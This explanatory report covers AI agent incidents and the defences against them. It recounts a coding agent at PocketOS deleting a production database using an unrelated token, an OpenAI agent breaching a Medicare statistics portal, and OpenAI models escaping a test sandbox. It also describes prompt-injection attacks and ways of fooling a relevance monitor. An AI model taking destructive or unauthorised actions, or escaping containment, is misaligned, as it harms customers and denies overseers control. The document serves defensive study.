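Nothing known about the theft shows that it needed AI. Many companies have remote-administration software that lets IT staff install programs and run commands on employees' computers. If B's account had given access to such software, with rights over the computers of A and C, the attackers could have taken over both computers that way. The rest of the attack would have been the same, because it relied on A's token and the signing service.

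The AI tool may still have made the attack easier if it was available to more employees than remote-administration software usually is. Companies normally limit that software to a few administrators and monitor it closely because they understand how powerful it is. An internal AI tool is more useful when more employees can use it and it connects to more systems, so a company could give an ordinary engineer a route into colleagues' computers that it would have refused as a request for remote administration. To tell whether this happened at Binance, we would need to know what B could do through the tool and whether B could have done the same to A's computer without it.

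Even before the answer is known, it makes sense to control an internal AI tool as strictly as remote-administration software if it can change anything on another person's computer. A company could also block the tool from reaching the computers of people with access to payment systems. Those people would lose some of the tool's help unless the company ran a separate copy for them.

Segal's advice applies to attacks with or without AI. Employees should run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Segal adds that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job on a company laptop. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom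 Muncaster quotes, considers developers' laptops among the hardest devices to secure without disrupting work. That is another reason why a token on one of them should not provide a path to the signing service.

### Frozen funds and who bore the loss

Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals on the night of the theft. Claims Journal reports that customers could not withdraw anything for almost two days, until Binance began reopening withdrawals in stages on 1 November. Reports differ on how much customers then took out. A Bloomberg headline on the same site gives net outflows of $3.6 billion, but $4.72 billion was reported elsewhere. By 3 November, hourly deposits had begun to exceed withdrawals.

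Tether and Circle froze part of the stolen money. Each company issues a token meant to be worth one dollar and can block any wallet that holds it. According to Novaknown, Tether froze 971.1 million tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million three minutes later. *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives a total of more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm. Tether and Circle could act while Binance was still trying to regain control of its own wallet because every transfer of their tokens has to pass a check they control.

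By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion taken, or 45%, had been frozen or intercepted. Freezing a token keeps the thieves from using it but does not by itself return it to Binance. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer to freeze them. Novaknown cites an estimate by the analytics firm TRM Labs that the attackers still held about $2.4 billion in these two currencies.

Binance promised to cover the whole loss. By 31 October it had replaced 98% of the affected assets, using its own treasury and two insurance funds, and was still buying the rest, which were harder to obtain. Customers temporarily lost access to their money, but they will lose none of it if Binance keeps its promise. Few exchanges could replace billions of dollars this way, and customers of a smaller one might have borne much of the loss. The theft also affected people who had never used Binance, because Bitcoin's price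 fell by more than 4% afterwards, to nearly $76,000, and had recovered only part of that by 3 November.

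## PocketOS and Services Australia: harm from agents without an attacker

Thieves who broke into Binance left its customers unable to withdraw money for almost two days, but customers can lose a service just as suddenly without an attack. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database behind PocketOS's live service. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. No published account of the deletion mentions an intruder or a planted instruction, so an injection filter would have had nothing to block.

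### Nine seconds at Railway

PocketOS used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using a token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

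Railway's programming interface (API) accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database. Crane gives the time as nine seconds.

In Railway's reply, a blog post titled *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the main events but disagrees with Crane on some important details.

| Detail | Crane, the day after | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
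| What the token allowed | Every operation, including deleting volumes | Access to the whole account, the broadest of four levels |
| Narrower tokens | Did not exist | Existed, but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious |
| Deletion through the API | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate, with no undo, although the dashboard allowed 48 hours |
| Backups | In the same volume as the data, and lost with it | Looked unavailable afterwards, but Railway also kept disaster backups offsite |
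| What came back | Data from a three-month-old backup | All the data |

The accounts in the last row differ because they were written at different times. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that Railway had recovered it.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published the answer as a confession. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The token and the request are better evidence than this reply, because Railway confirms both. A language model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which may not match what produced the action.

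### Four failures

The agent exceeded its task, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS had given it safety rules, and the one it quoted in its answer prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a volume at a hosting company, though an experienced engineer would have understood its purpose. A broader rule might have made the deletion less likely, but its effect would still have depended on how the model interpreted it.

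A better model may not solve this. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

The second failure was that the token could do more than PocketOS believed. PocketOS knew what the token had been created for, but the token's permissions were not limited to that purpose. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if anyone had known it could delete production volumes. Railway's chief executive seems to have been surprised too, since Crane quotes him as replying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

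Crane claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, which seems too strong. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But Abdelwahab describes only where these three kinds of token work, not which actions they allow. If PocketOS needed a token to change the domains of its live service, even the narrowest kind might also have been able to delete the live database. The fourth level, OAuth, has more detailed permissions, but Railway designed it for outside applications. A credential limited to one task would have to restrict both where it works and which actions it allows.

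The reach formula for the invoice company counted the permissions that an agent holds. For a coding agent, these have to include the permissions of every credential in any file it can open. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer commented that others should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key in a random file. That is sensible advice, but a company may not know which of its keys are production keys. It can find out by using each stored token to try to delete a disposable volume in a separate project. If the deletion succeeds, the token is too powerful to leave where an agent can read it.

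The third failure was that Railway's API did not ask for confirmation. It had always carried out any authenticated request at once, because customers' automated release scripts relied on that. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message. Asking the caller to type the word "DELETE" would add little protection, since an agent can type it too.

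Railway chose a delay instead. Deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, and customers can undo them until then. Railway does not have to identify whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request, and existing scripts keep working. However, someone has to notice the deletion in time. A company would notice a missing live database within minutes, but if an archive were deleted on a Friday afternoon, the company might not notice until Monday, after the 48 hours had passed. A delay also does not help with actions that cannot be undone, such as sending confidential data to a stranger.

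Finally, the deletion also removed the backups. According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing a volume and an independent 1% chance of losing a separate copy. The chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If the copy is on the same volume, the chance is one in 100, the same as with no backup. Storing the copy elsewhere does not protect it from an agent whose token can delete both.

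The token apparently could not reach Railway's offsite disaster backups, and PocketOS got its data back. But Railway keeps those backups for events such as hardware failures and the loss of a data centre, and PocketOS did not know whether it could count on them. A backup is much less useful to a company with customers waiting if nobody can tell how long it will take to restore.

### Saturday at the rental counters

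The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, which lacked every reservation and customer account created since it was made. When people arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars, the rental firms had no record of who they were.

Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous 90 days were missing from the restored database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out. Railway's recovery of the full database must have made it easier, although PocketOS then presumably had to combine the recovered records with whatever the firms had entered over the weekend.

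The rental firms had chosen PocketOS, which some had used for five years, but not Cursor, Claude or Railway. They probably had no reason to know that a coding agent could reach their bookings. The drivers had chosen only a rental firm. Neither the firms nor the drivers could have checked the scope of a token at a supplier's supplier.

A rental firm could still have limited the damage by exporting the coming week's bookings to its own computer every night. On a Saturday morning the file would be at most a few hours out of date, and staff could use it to hand out cars. It would also help if PocketOS went offline for any other reason. However, the firm would then have another copy of customers' personal details to protect.

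### Founder, tool maker and host

Crane blamed the deletion on Cursor, Railway and poor backup design, and judged Railway's failure arguably the worst because it affected every customer with production data there. Crane put off discussing the model's own responsibility, and wrote less about PocketOS's choices. The company kept a powerful token where its agent could read it, let the agent send requests to the hosting service, and had no recent copy of its customers' data outside Railway.

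Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab quotes Cursor on this deletion, so the company's position is harder to establish. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails that "can stop" actions that might destroy production environments. He also notes that Cursor's published advice emphasises human approval for privileged operations, which leaves part of the responsibility with the customer. But Crane responds that Cursor markets these protections as working, and cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the tool enforced its read-only planning mode.

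Abdelwahab's post spreads the responsibility more widely. Abdelwahab writes that the API worked as it always had and that the agent acted on its own interpretation of the task, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made it easiest to end up with too much access. Abdelwahab argues that agents should use the connections Railway designed for them, in particular its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can access.

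Crane had warned customers against that server, saying it used the same authorisation model. Abdelwahab's description suggests that the server is considerably narrower. But the post goes too far in claiming that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers a fixed set of tools. Kanchi's experiments with release pipelines showed that an agent can misuse a permitted tool.

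All three companies could have prevented the loss, but they were not equally well placed to do so. PocketOS could protect only itself, and only if it knew what the token could do, whereas Railway could protect all its customers with one change, which it made within days. The strongest argument for holding Railway mainly responsible is that its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours. Railway had recognised that people delete things by mistake, but it had not applied the same protection to requests from software.

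### An agent on a Medicare website

PocketOS had contracts with the companies involved, but Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's public health insurance (Medicare), had no contract with the operator of the agent that entered its website.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for figures such as health spending. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that this happened during internal training and evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent had been tasked with researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls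 it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Like PocketOS's agent, OpenAI's agent went beyond a harmless task. It had no permission to open the non-public files, whereas PocketOS's agent had a valid token.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or deleted anything. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed", though investigations were continuing. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information,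 which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's description of it as a source of non-sensitive statistics.

The dispute was mostly about how long the agency had to wait to hear of it.

| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the access |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI had documented it, but the agency did not know |
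| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email lay unread in the agency's inbox |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Agency staff checked the report and confirmed the weakness |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | The Prime Minister's office did not yet know |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", so staff could easily have mistaken the email for one of the many reports that outside researchers send about possible weaknesses. The email might have reached senior officials sooner if OpenAI had begun it by stating that its own agent had entered the server.

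The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not alert senior officials early to the wider implications.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports him as saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and a premature warning can send a security team looking for a breach that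 never happened. But a few days of unnecessary checking does less harm than leaving a weakness open for another month, when somebody with worse intentions could find it too.

A deadline for notice would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell Services Australia within 72 hours of documenting the access, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the event. To shorten the remaining delay, a developer has to notice what its agents are doing while they run. OpenAI found this case in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs.

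Other organisations are likely to receive similar notices. PM&C expects more such incidents and cites later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic of comparable ones outside Australia. Information Age reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the October hearing that the company had looked for evidence of unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

### What an organisation without a contract can do

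An organisation in the position of Services Australia can detect some of what an agent does on its servers. Its records may show unusual requests, opened files or a new file that no staff member created, but they are unlikely to show whose agent it was, what task it had, or whether anyone intended the intrusion. Intent is hard to judge from outside because people also point agents at other companies' systems deliberately. *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform* (Waqas, 2026) describes one such case.

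The agency detected nothing for almost three months. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. PM&C concludes that developers have the best view of how their models behave. The organisation therefore depends on the developer for the facts as well as the warning. Services Australia could confirm the weakness itself, but it had to rely partly on OpenAI's records to establish what the agent had been trying to do.

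Prevention is more within its control. Kwon, whose company's agent had broken in, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice was right, because criminals can also exploit a weakness that an agent finds by accident. PM&C recommends reducing old technology and limiting which systems face the internet, and The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reports that the government will retire vulnerable systems faster. The statistics portal could also hold only files that are already public, with everything else on a server it cannot reach, so that an intruder who got into the portal would find little that was not already published.

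Blocking all AI agents would be a poor solution for a public website. Services Australia wants outside AI tools to give people correct information about its services, and iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use* describes how the agency has been adapting its public pages for them. A notice asking agents to keep out of certain files would not be an enforcement point either, because it would work only if the agent complied.

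The organisation can demand much less. A customer of OpenAI can negotiate a contract that provides for prompt notice, access to records and compensation, but Services Australia had no such contract. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence, and later apologised, promised money for cyber defence and set up a local task force. But it was dealing with a national government whose prime minister had complained to OpenAI's chief executive and whose parliament could question the company's executives in public. A small business among the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified would have had far less influence.

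The government is considering whether the access broke Australian law. It has also looked at giving Services Australia power to make other organisations disclose breaches quickly. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, this power would cover breaches involving government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. The agent apparently accessed no personal information, so the power might not have applied here.

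PM&C recommends that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry they would welcome such a requirement. The government accepted this and the review's 17 other recommendations on 10 November, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), they create no reporting duty and set no start date.

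In the meantime, an organisation can make itself easier to warn by publishing a contact for urgent incidents, separate from the inbox for routine vulnerability reports, and having someone check it at weekends. It can also decide in advance who needs to hear about an intrusion by an outside agent. At Services Australia, these steps could have prevented most of the nine-day delay between OpenAI's email and the Prime Minister's office hearing of it, but they could not have shortened the 83 days before the email arrived.

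## Designs that enforce limits outside the agent

PocketOS's written rule against destructive commands depended on its agent's judgment, but the delay that Railway later put on deletions applies whatever the agent decides. Several recent designs apply this kind of limit to whole systems of agents. Their developers assume that an agent will sometimes make mistakes or be deceived, so they enforce the rules in a component the agent cannot change, such as a payment service or a separate processor.

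OpenAI's August 2026 guide illustrates the idea with a coding agent. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug in a private repository that contains instructions to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The agent may try to do both, but the repository's policies block the changes. The agent's credential also only lets it propose a fix, not merge it into the product, so the attempt wastes some time but nothing harmful reaches production.

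OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from advisory ones, such as a second model that reviews a request and recommends asking a person. A reviewing model can flag ambiguous cases that no fixed rule covers, but OpenAI advises against relying on it alone to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. The results of Bappy and colleagues support this advice, since their reviewing agents seldom helped the pipeline recover after a successful attack.

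### One invoice, from login to payment

Applied to the box maker's invoice, OpenAI's design could work as follows. The order number and the time limit are invented.

1. An employee in accounts logs in through the company's single sign-on and asks the agents to settle order 4417, for boxes worth €8,200. Each agent's runtime, the running software that does its work, has an identity of its own, so the company can tell the employee's actions from the agents'.
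2. The company's system issues a task token, a credential tied to this employee, these runtimes and this purpose. It covers order 4417 and at most €8,200.
3. When the payment is due, the payer's software exchanges the task token for a narrower credential. This one works only at the payment service, only for this payment and only for ten minutes. A credential manager holds it, so it never enters the model's context.
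4. The payment service checks the credential and then the payment itself. The account must be the registered one for the supplier on order 4417, the amount must be within €8,200, and nobody may have paid the order already.
5. The service records who started the task, which runtime acted, what it requested, whether the service allowed it and what changed.

The fourth step eases the trade-off that Surapani and colleagues describe, in which a check close to the resource is hard to bypass but has little information about the task. Here the credential carries the task's limits to the payment service. An agent misled by a forged email can still request a payment to a stranger, but the service will refuse it.

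The limits must come from a source the email cannot influence. If the reader copied the supplier and amount from the email into the task token, whoever wrote the email would be setting the limits. In this example, the limits come from the employee and the order database, so the database needs the same protection as the supplier register.

Short-lived credentials also limit the damage from theft. A thief could use the payer's credential for only ten minutes and to pay only one payee, whereas the tokens at Context.ai were long-lasting. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Another service may still hold a valid token after the employee stops the task, and work already under way may continue if the employee only revokes the credential. A company needs to be able to do both, and should practise doing so before it gives agents much autonomy.

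OpenAI's guide gives no figures on the effort involved, so Kanchi's doubt that companies can limit permissions to individual tasks at scale remains unanswered. The invoice company could probably do this, because it repeats one kind of task and already keeps orders in a database. A general office assistant is harder to limit, because somebody would have to translate each new request into precise limits, and if a model did this, its mistakes would end up in the limits.

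### Paying a bill and signing a contract

OpenAI's example of the invoice agent that tries to renew a subscription shows what a task token adds to an ordinary payment limit. Paying an invoice for delivered boxes settles a debt the company already has, while renewing a subscription creates a new one, so the authority to pay the invoice doesn't include the authority to renew.

The agent could not use the token for order 4417 to get a credential for the renewal, because the renewal is not part of that order. It would have to stop and request a new grant. An employee who wants the subscription could approve the grant quickly, and OpenAI recommends putting a time limit on such a grant instead of permanently expanding the agent's permissions.

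The protection would disappear if the same agents could also create purchase orders, because they could then order the renewal and pay for it in two steps that are each permitted. OpenAI therefore recommends testing capabilities in combination as well as one at a time. For the invoice company, this means not letting the agents that pay for orders also place them.

### Passing on less authority at each step

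The reach formula for the invoice company took the union of the permissions of every agent that one agent can set in motion. Safe delegation uses an intersection. Write T(s) for the authority that the sender s holds for the current task, and P(r) for the permissions that the company lets the receiver r use or pass on. The receiver should then get

A = T(s) ∩ P(r).

Suppose the supplier register lists 200 suppliers, and the payer may pay any of them up to €10,000 without a person's approval. Under the union, a forged email that misleads the reader could lead to a €10,000 payment to every supplier, €2 million in total, and nothing stops the agents from paying them all again. Under the intersection, the payer receives authority to pay only the €8,200 and the one supplier that the task covers.

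The intersection also cannot exceed the receiver's own limit. If a finance director starts a task with authority to pay €50,000, the payer can still pay only €10,000. ServiceNow's role masking applies the same principle to an administrator's roles.

The words "or pass on" are needed because the matcher sits between the reader and the payer and cannot make payments itself. If P(matcher) contained only what the matcher may do with its own tools, the authority to pay would be lost when the task reached it, and no supplier would be paid. The company has to let the matcher forward a payment request without being able to carry it out. An administrator who finds this distinction awkward may give the matcher payment rights, which would bring back much of the original problem.

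Authority can only stay the same or shrink as it passes along the chain. Some legitimate tasks will therefore stop halfway, for example when the box maker adds a delivery charge that brings the invoice to €8,260, above the limit. OpenAI suggests telling operators which limit blocked the task and what evidence would justify an exception. Without that information, employees may move the work to a tool with fewer controls.

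### Proving who delegated what

A task token is fairly simple to check inside one company. When agents belong to different companies, each side has to recognise the other's credentials, which requires a common standard. One candidate is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman and others submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. OpenAI cites it among the frameworks and protocols that people are extending for agents, but notes that it is an individual draft, not an IETF standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it can change or lapse, so a supplier that says it follows the draft is promising much less than one that says it follows a finished standard.

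Authentication and authorization determine who may act, but companies also need to know who acted when something goes wrong. Suppose the invoice company asks an outside firm's agent to check the tax on an invoice, and the answer leads to a false payment. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose signed records that companies could use to check which company's system released the exact text of the answer and whether the invoice company really delegated the task to the outside firm.

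For the first question, the software that runs the agent signs a hash of each output. The agent doesn't hold the signing key, so a misled model cannot sign a false record by itself. For the second question, Liu and Yu compare three kinds of delegation record. Only the company that receives the task signs the two simpler kinds, while the company that delegates it also signs the third.

Call the invoice company A and the tax firm B. The record τ contains a hash of A's own record and the details of B's, including B's output hash and an expiry time. With k for each company's public key and σ for its signature, a delegation between companies counts only if

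Verify(k_A, τ, σ_A) = 1 and Verify(k_B, τ, σ_B) = 1.

In the simpler designs, a thief who steals B's key can hash any visible record from A, sign a new record with the stolen key and make it appear that A delegated the task. In the third design, the thief also needs A's signature. If both keys leak, all three designs fail.

The prototype rejected all 27,000 altered records that Liu and Yu gave it. They rightly treat this as evidence that the program follows its rules, not as a measure of its security against new attacks. They also ran a small workflow that used A2A, an MCP tool and a language model, 30 times with each kind of record tested. The workflow took 770.8 milliseconds on average without records and 813.1 with two-signature records, an increase of 5.5%. It took even longer with one-signature records, 826.2 milliseconds, although they require less work, so variation in the model's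 speed probably accounts for part of these differences. In a separate test on three Amazon servers, creating a record took 3.7 milliseconds and full verification took 5.0, excluding the time for encrypted connections or a key-management service.

Requiring two signatures means that A's signing service must be online whenever A's agent delegates, or the delegation fails. Liu and Yu consider the less demanding records adequate inside a single company.

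The design still depends on trust in the software that observes and signs outputs, the signing keys, the registry that controls which companies may take part, and the program that verifies the records. It doesn't require trust in the model, the tools or the network. A signed record doesn't show that an output was safe, just as a valid signature on LiteLLM's October release did not show that the release was free of malware. If a planted instruction changes the tax firm's answer, the record will accurately show that the firm released the wrong answer. This helps the invoice company decide whom to call and which credentials to revoke, but the payment may already have gone through.

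### Restricting what a stranger's text can do

The designs so far limit actions. Others limit how far untrusted text can influence the agent before it acts.

The simplest of these designs is Meta's "Rule of Two" (2025), under which an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: it can process untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but it also covers harmful changes that don't leak data, such as a false payment.

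The rule has no single attack success rate, because the result depends on which property a company removes and how well it enforces the removal. Applying the rule to each agent separately would also miss the danger in the invoice workflow. The reader agent processes strangers' emails and has access to a private mailbox. The payer agent has access to a sensitive system and makes changes there. Each agent passes because it has only two of the three properties, but the reader agent sends the payer agent a message, so the workflow as a whole has all three. The company would have to apply the rule to the whole chain or put a fixed check between the two agents.

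CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading. One model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details such as a payment amount from emails and documents. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each detail came from and checks a policy before each action. For example, a company could allow the amount to come from an email but require the account number to come from its supplier register.

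If the first model writes the plan before reading a planted instruction, that instruction cannot add a step to the plan. But many legitimate tasks depend on instructions that appear along the way, such as a website's request for a verification code, and a plan made in advance may have no step for them.

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, try to keep such instructions while leaving out malicious ones. At first their defence trusts only the user's request. Each time a tool returns something, a small language model splits the text into pieces and judges whether each is necessary for the task. Write q for the request and Eₜ for everything that the defence trusts after step t. Then

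E₀ = {q} and Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ ∪ {the pieces judged relevant at step t}.

Zhang and Lu compared ATrust with CaMeL and other defences on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attacks. AgentDyn has 60 longer tasks and 560 attacks, and the outside text the agent reads often contains instructions it needs to follow. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, in percent. PIGuard is a filter that looks for malicious text, and AuthGraph is another defence that controls the agent's execution.

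| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 61.3 | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| PIGuard | 1.2 | 18.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AuthGraph | 1.0 | 58.0 | 2.0 | 47.0 |
| ATrust | 1.2 | 66.8 | 4.4 | 61.1 |

CaMeL stopped every attack in these tests but completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. Without attacks, it completed 33.9% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 70.9% for the undefended agent. These figures come from the developers of a competing defence, and CaMeL's results depend partly on how its policies are written. Still, its failure on AgentDyn is unsurprising, because CaMeL fixes the plan early and the test requires changing it.

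ATrust used 9% to 16% more tokens than the undefended agent, a modest increase. Its remaining failures matter more because an attacker can keep trying. A company that cannot accept that risk for payments also needs a check at the payment service.

ATrust is also only partly an outside limit, because another model decides what to trust and an attacker can try to persuade that model. Zhang and Lu tested this with GPT-4o mini as the agent. Adding a sentence that claimed all the sources were trusted and useful raised the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 3.6% to 12.1%, while an automated search for better wording raised it to 8.3%. Both rates are much lower than the 50.2% without a defence, but such a sentence would have no effect on a fixed limit in a payment service.

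The small model's training is important. When Zhang and Lu replaced it with Qwen3-Coder, a much larger general model, the attack success rate rose to 35.1%. A company therefore couldn't get the same protection by having whatever model it already uses judge relevance.

Relevance is a particularly weak test for the invoice company. ATrust can discard a planted request to email the customer list because it is unrelated to paying for boxes, but a forged invoice with a new bank account is relevant to the task and could pass. CaMeL suits this workflow better, since the steps are the same each time and its policy can require a registered account. ATrust makes more sense for an assistant that must rely on unfamiliar websites, if other controls limit what it can spend or send.

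### NVIDIA's platform and the packages it lets through

NVIDIA (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several AI developers had reported that agents had escaped from test environments. The company wants to isolate agents, and compares this to how browsers made the web safer by isolating each page's code instead of trusting web developers to behave well.

The platform has two main parts. OpenShell, an open-source program, runs each agent in a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's product page, it denies access by default and grants permissions for the declared task, in a process that the model's output cannot influence. Its gateway checks an agent's actions before they reach the host machine. NVIDIA says the gateway's rules cover what the agent may read, write and run, which network addresses it may contact, and what it may delegate to outside tools.

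The second part, Sentry, monitors agents from a separate processor, the BlueField-4. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, this processor sits on the machine's only path to the model, so an intruder who takes over the main processor can't simply bypass it. An ordinary monitoring program on the same machine would be easier for the intruder to switch off.

The invoice company would need both these controls and its payment check. OpenShell could keep the reader from contacting the payment service. But the payer needs that connection, and a rule that allows it doesn't establish whether anybody ordered the boxes.

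TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that the platform could have prevented the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and other files for developers. In July, two OpenAI models reached Hugging Face's production systems during a test of their hacking abilities. They had escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, a server OpenAI had placed in the test environment so the models could install the tools they needed.

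In an October 2026 opinion article, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, Mario Vuksan of the security company ReversingLabs agrees with NVIDIA that rules should be enforced outside the agent, but objects that a policy can permit an installation without establishing what the package contains. ReversingLabs sells package inspection and is one of the platform's launch partners, so Vuksan has a commercial interest in the objection.

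Permission to install packages doesn't help an agent tell a genuine package from a malicious one. A rule that allowed LiteLLM would also have allowed its malicious releases, which used the same name. In a campaign that ReversingLabs calls PromptMink, attackers wrote a package's documentation to persuade AI coding assistants to use it, and an agent based on Claude Opus added the malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project.

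Inspection can fail too, as one of Vuksan's own examples shows. In early 2025, ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face in a type of archive that the site's scanner could not open. A company that inspects packages therefore still needs the sandbox. If malware gets through, a rule that blocks unknown network addresses can keep it from sending stolen keys to the attacker. Neither control would necessarily have stopped the July escape, because the flaw was in the proxy. Whether they did would have depended on what the proxy could contact after the models took control of it.

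Vuksan also points out that Sentry depends on particular NVIDIA hardware. An invoice company that runs its agents on rented servers could try OpenShell, but it might have to wait for its cloud provider to offer Sentry.

### Can a person catch what the agent hides?

Many designs leave the most serious decisions to a person. The invoice company requires approval for payments above €10,000, and the Rule of Two calls for supervision when an agent has all three properties. These rules protect the company only if the person notices that something is wrong.

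*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people, most of whom used AI often. Each participant completed three of nine office or everyday tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, the agent inflated the price of one travel option to favour a competitor. Afterwards the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

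Participants received one of three warnings: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. They noticed at rates of 8.6%, 20.0% and 25.0%, respectively. The alert's effect varied widely by task.

| Task | Noticed with the notice at the start | Noticed with the interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
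| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how hard the output was to check. Participants could quickly see that a cover letter looked wrong, but verifying a ticket price took more work. This is plausible, though the groups were fairly small and the paper reports their sizes inconsistently. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, while the tables list 183, 60 and 60. The general advantage of interrupting people is more convincing than the exact percentages.

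The experiment doesn't directly measure how well people approve payments. Nobody asked the participants to authorise a specific action, and a finance employee responsible for the money may look more carefully. On the other hand, the interrupting alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious. The researchers knew where the attacks were, but a company would have to detect them first.

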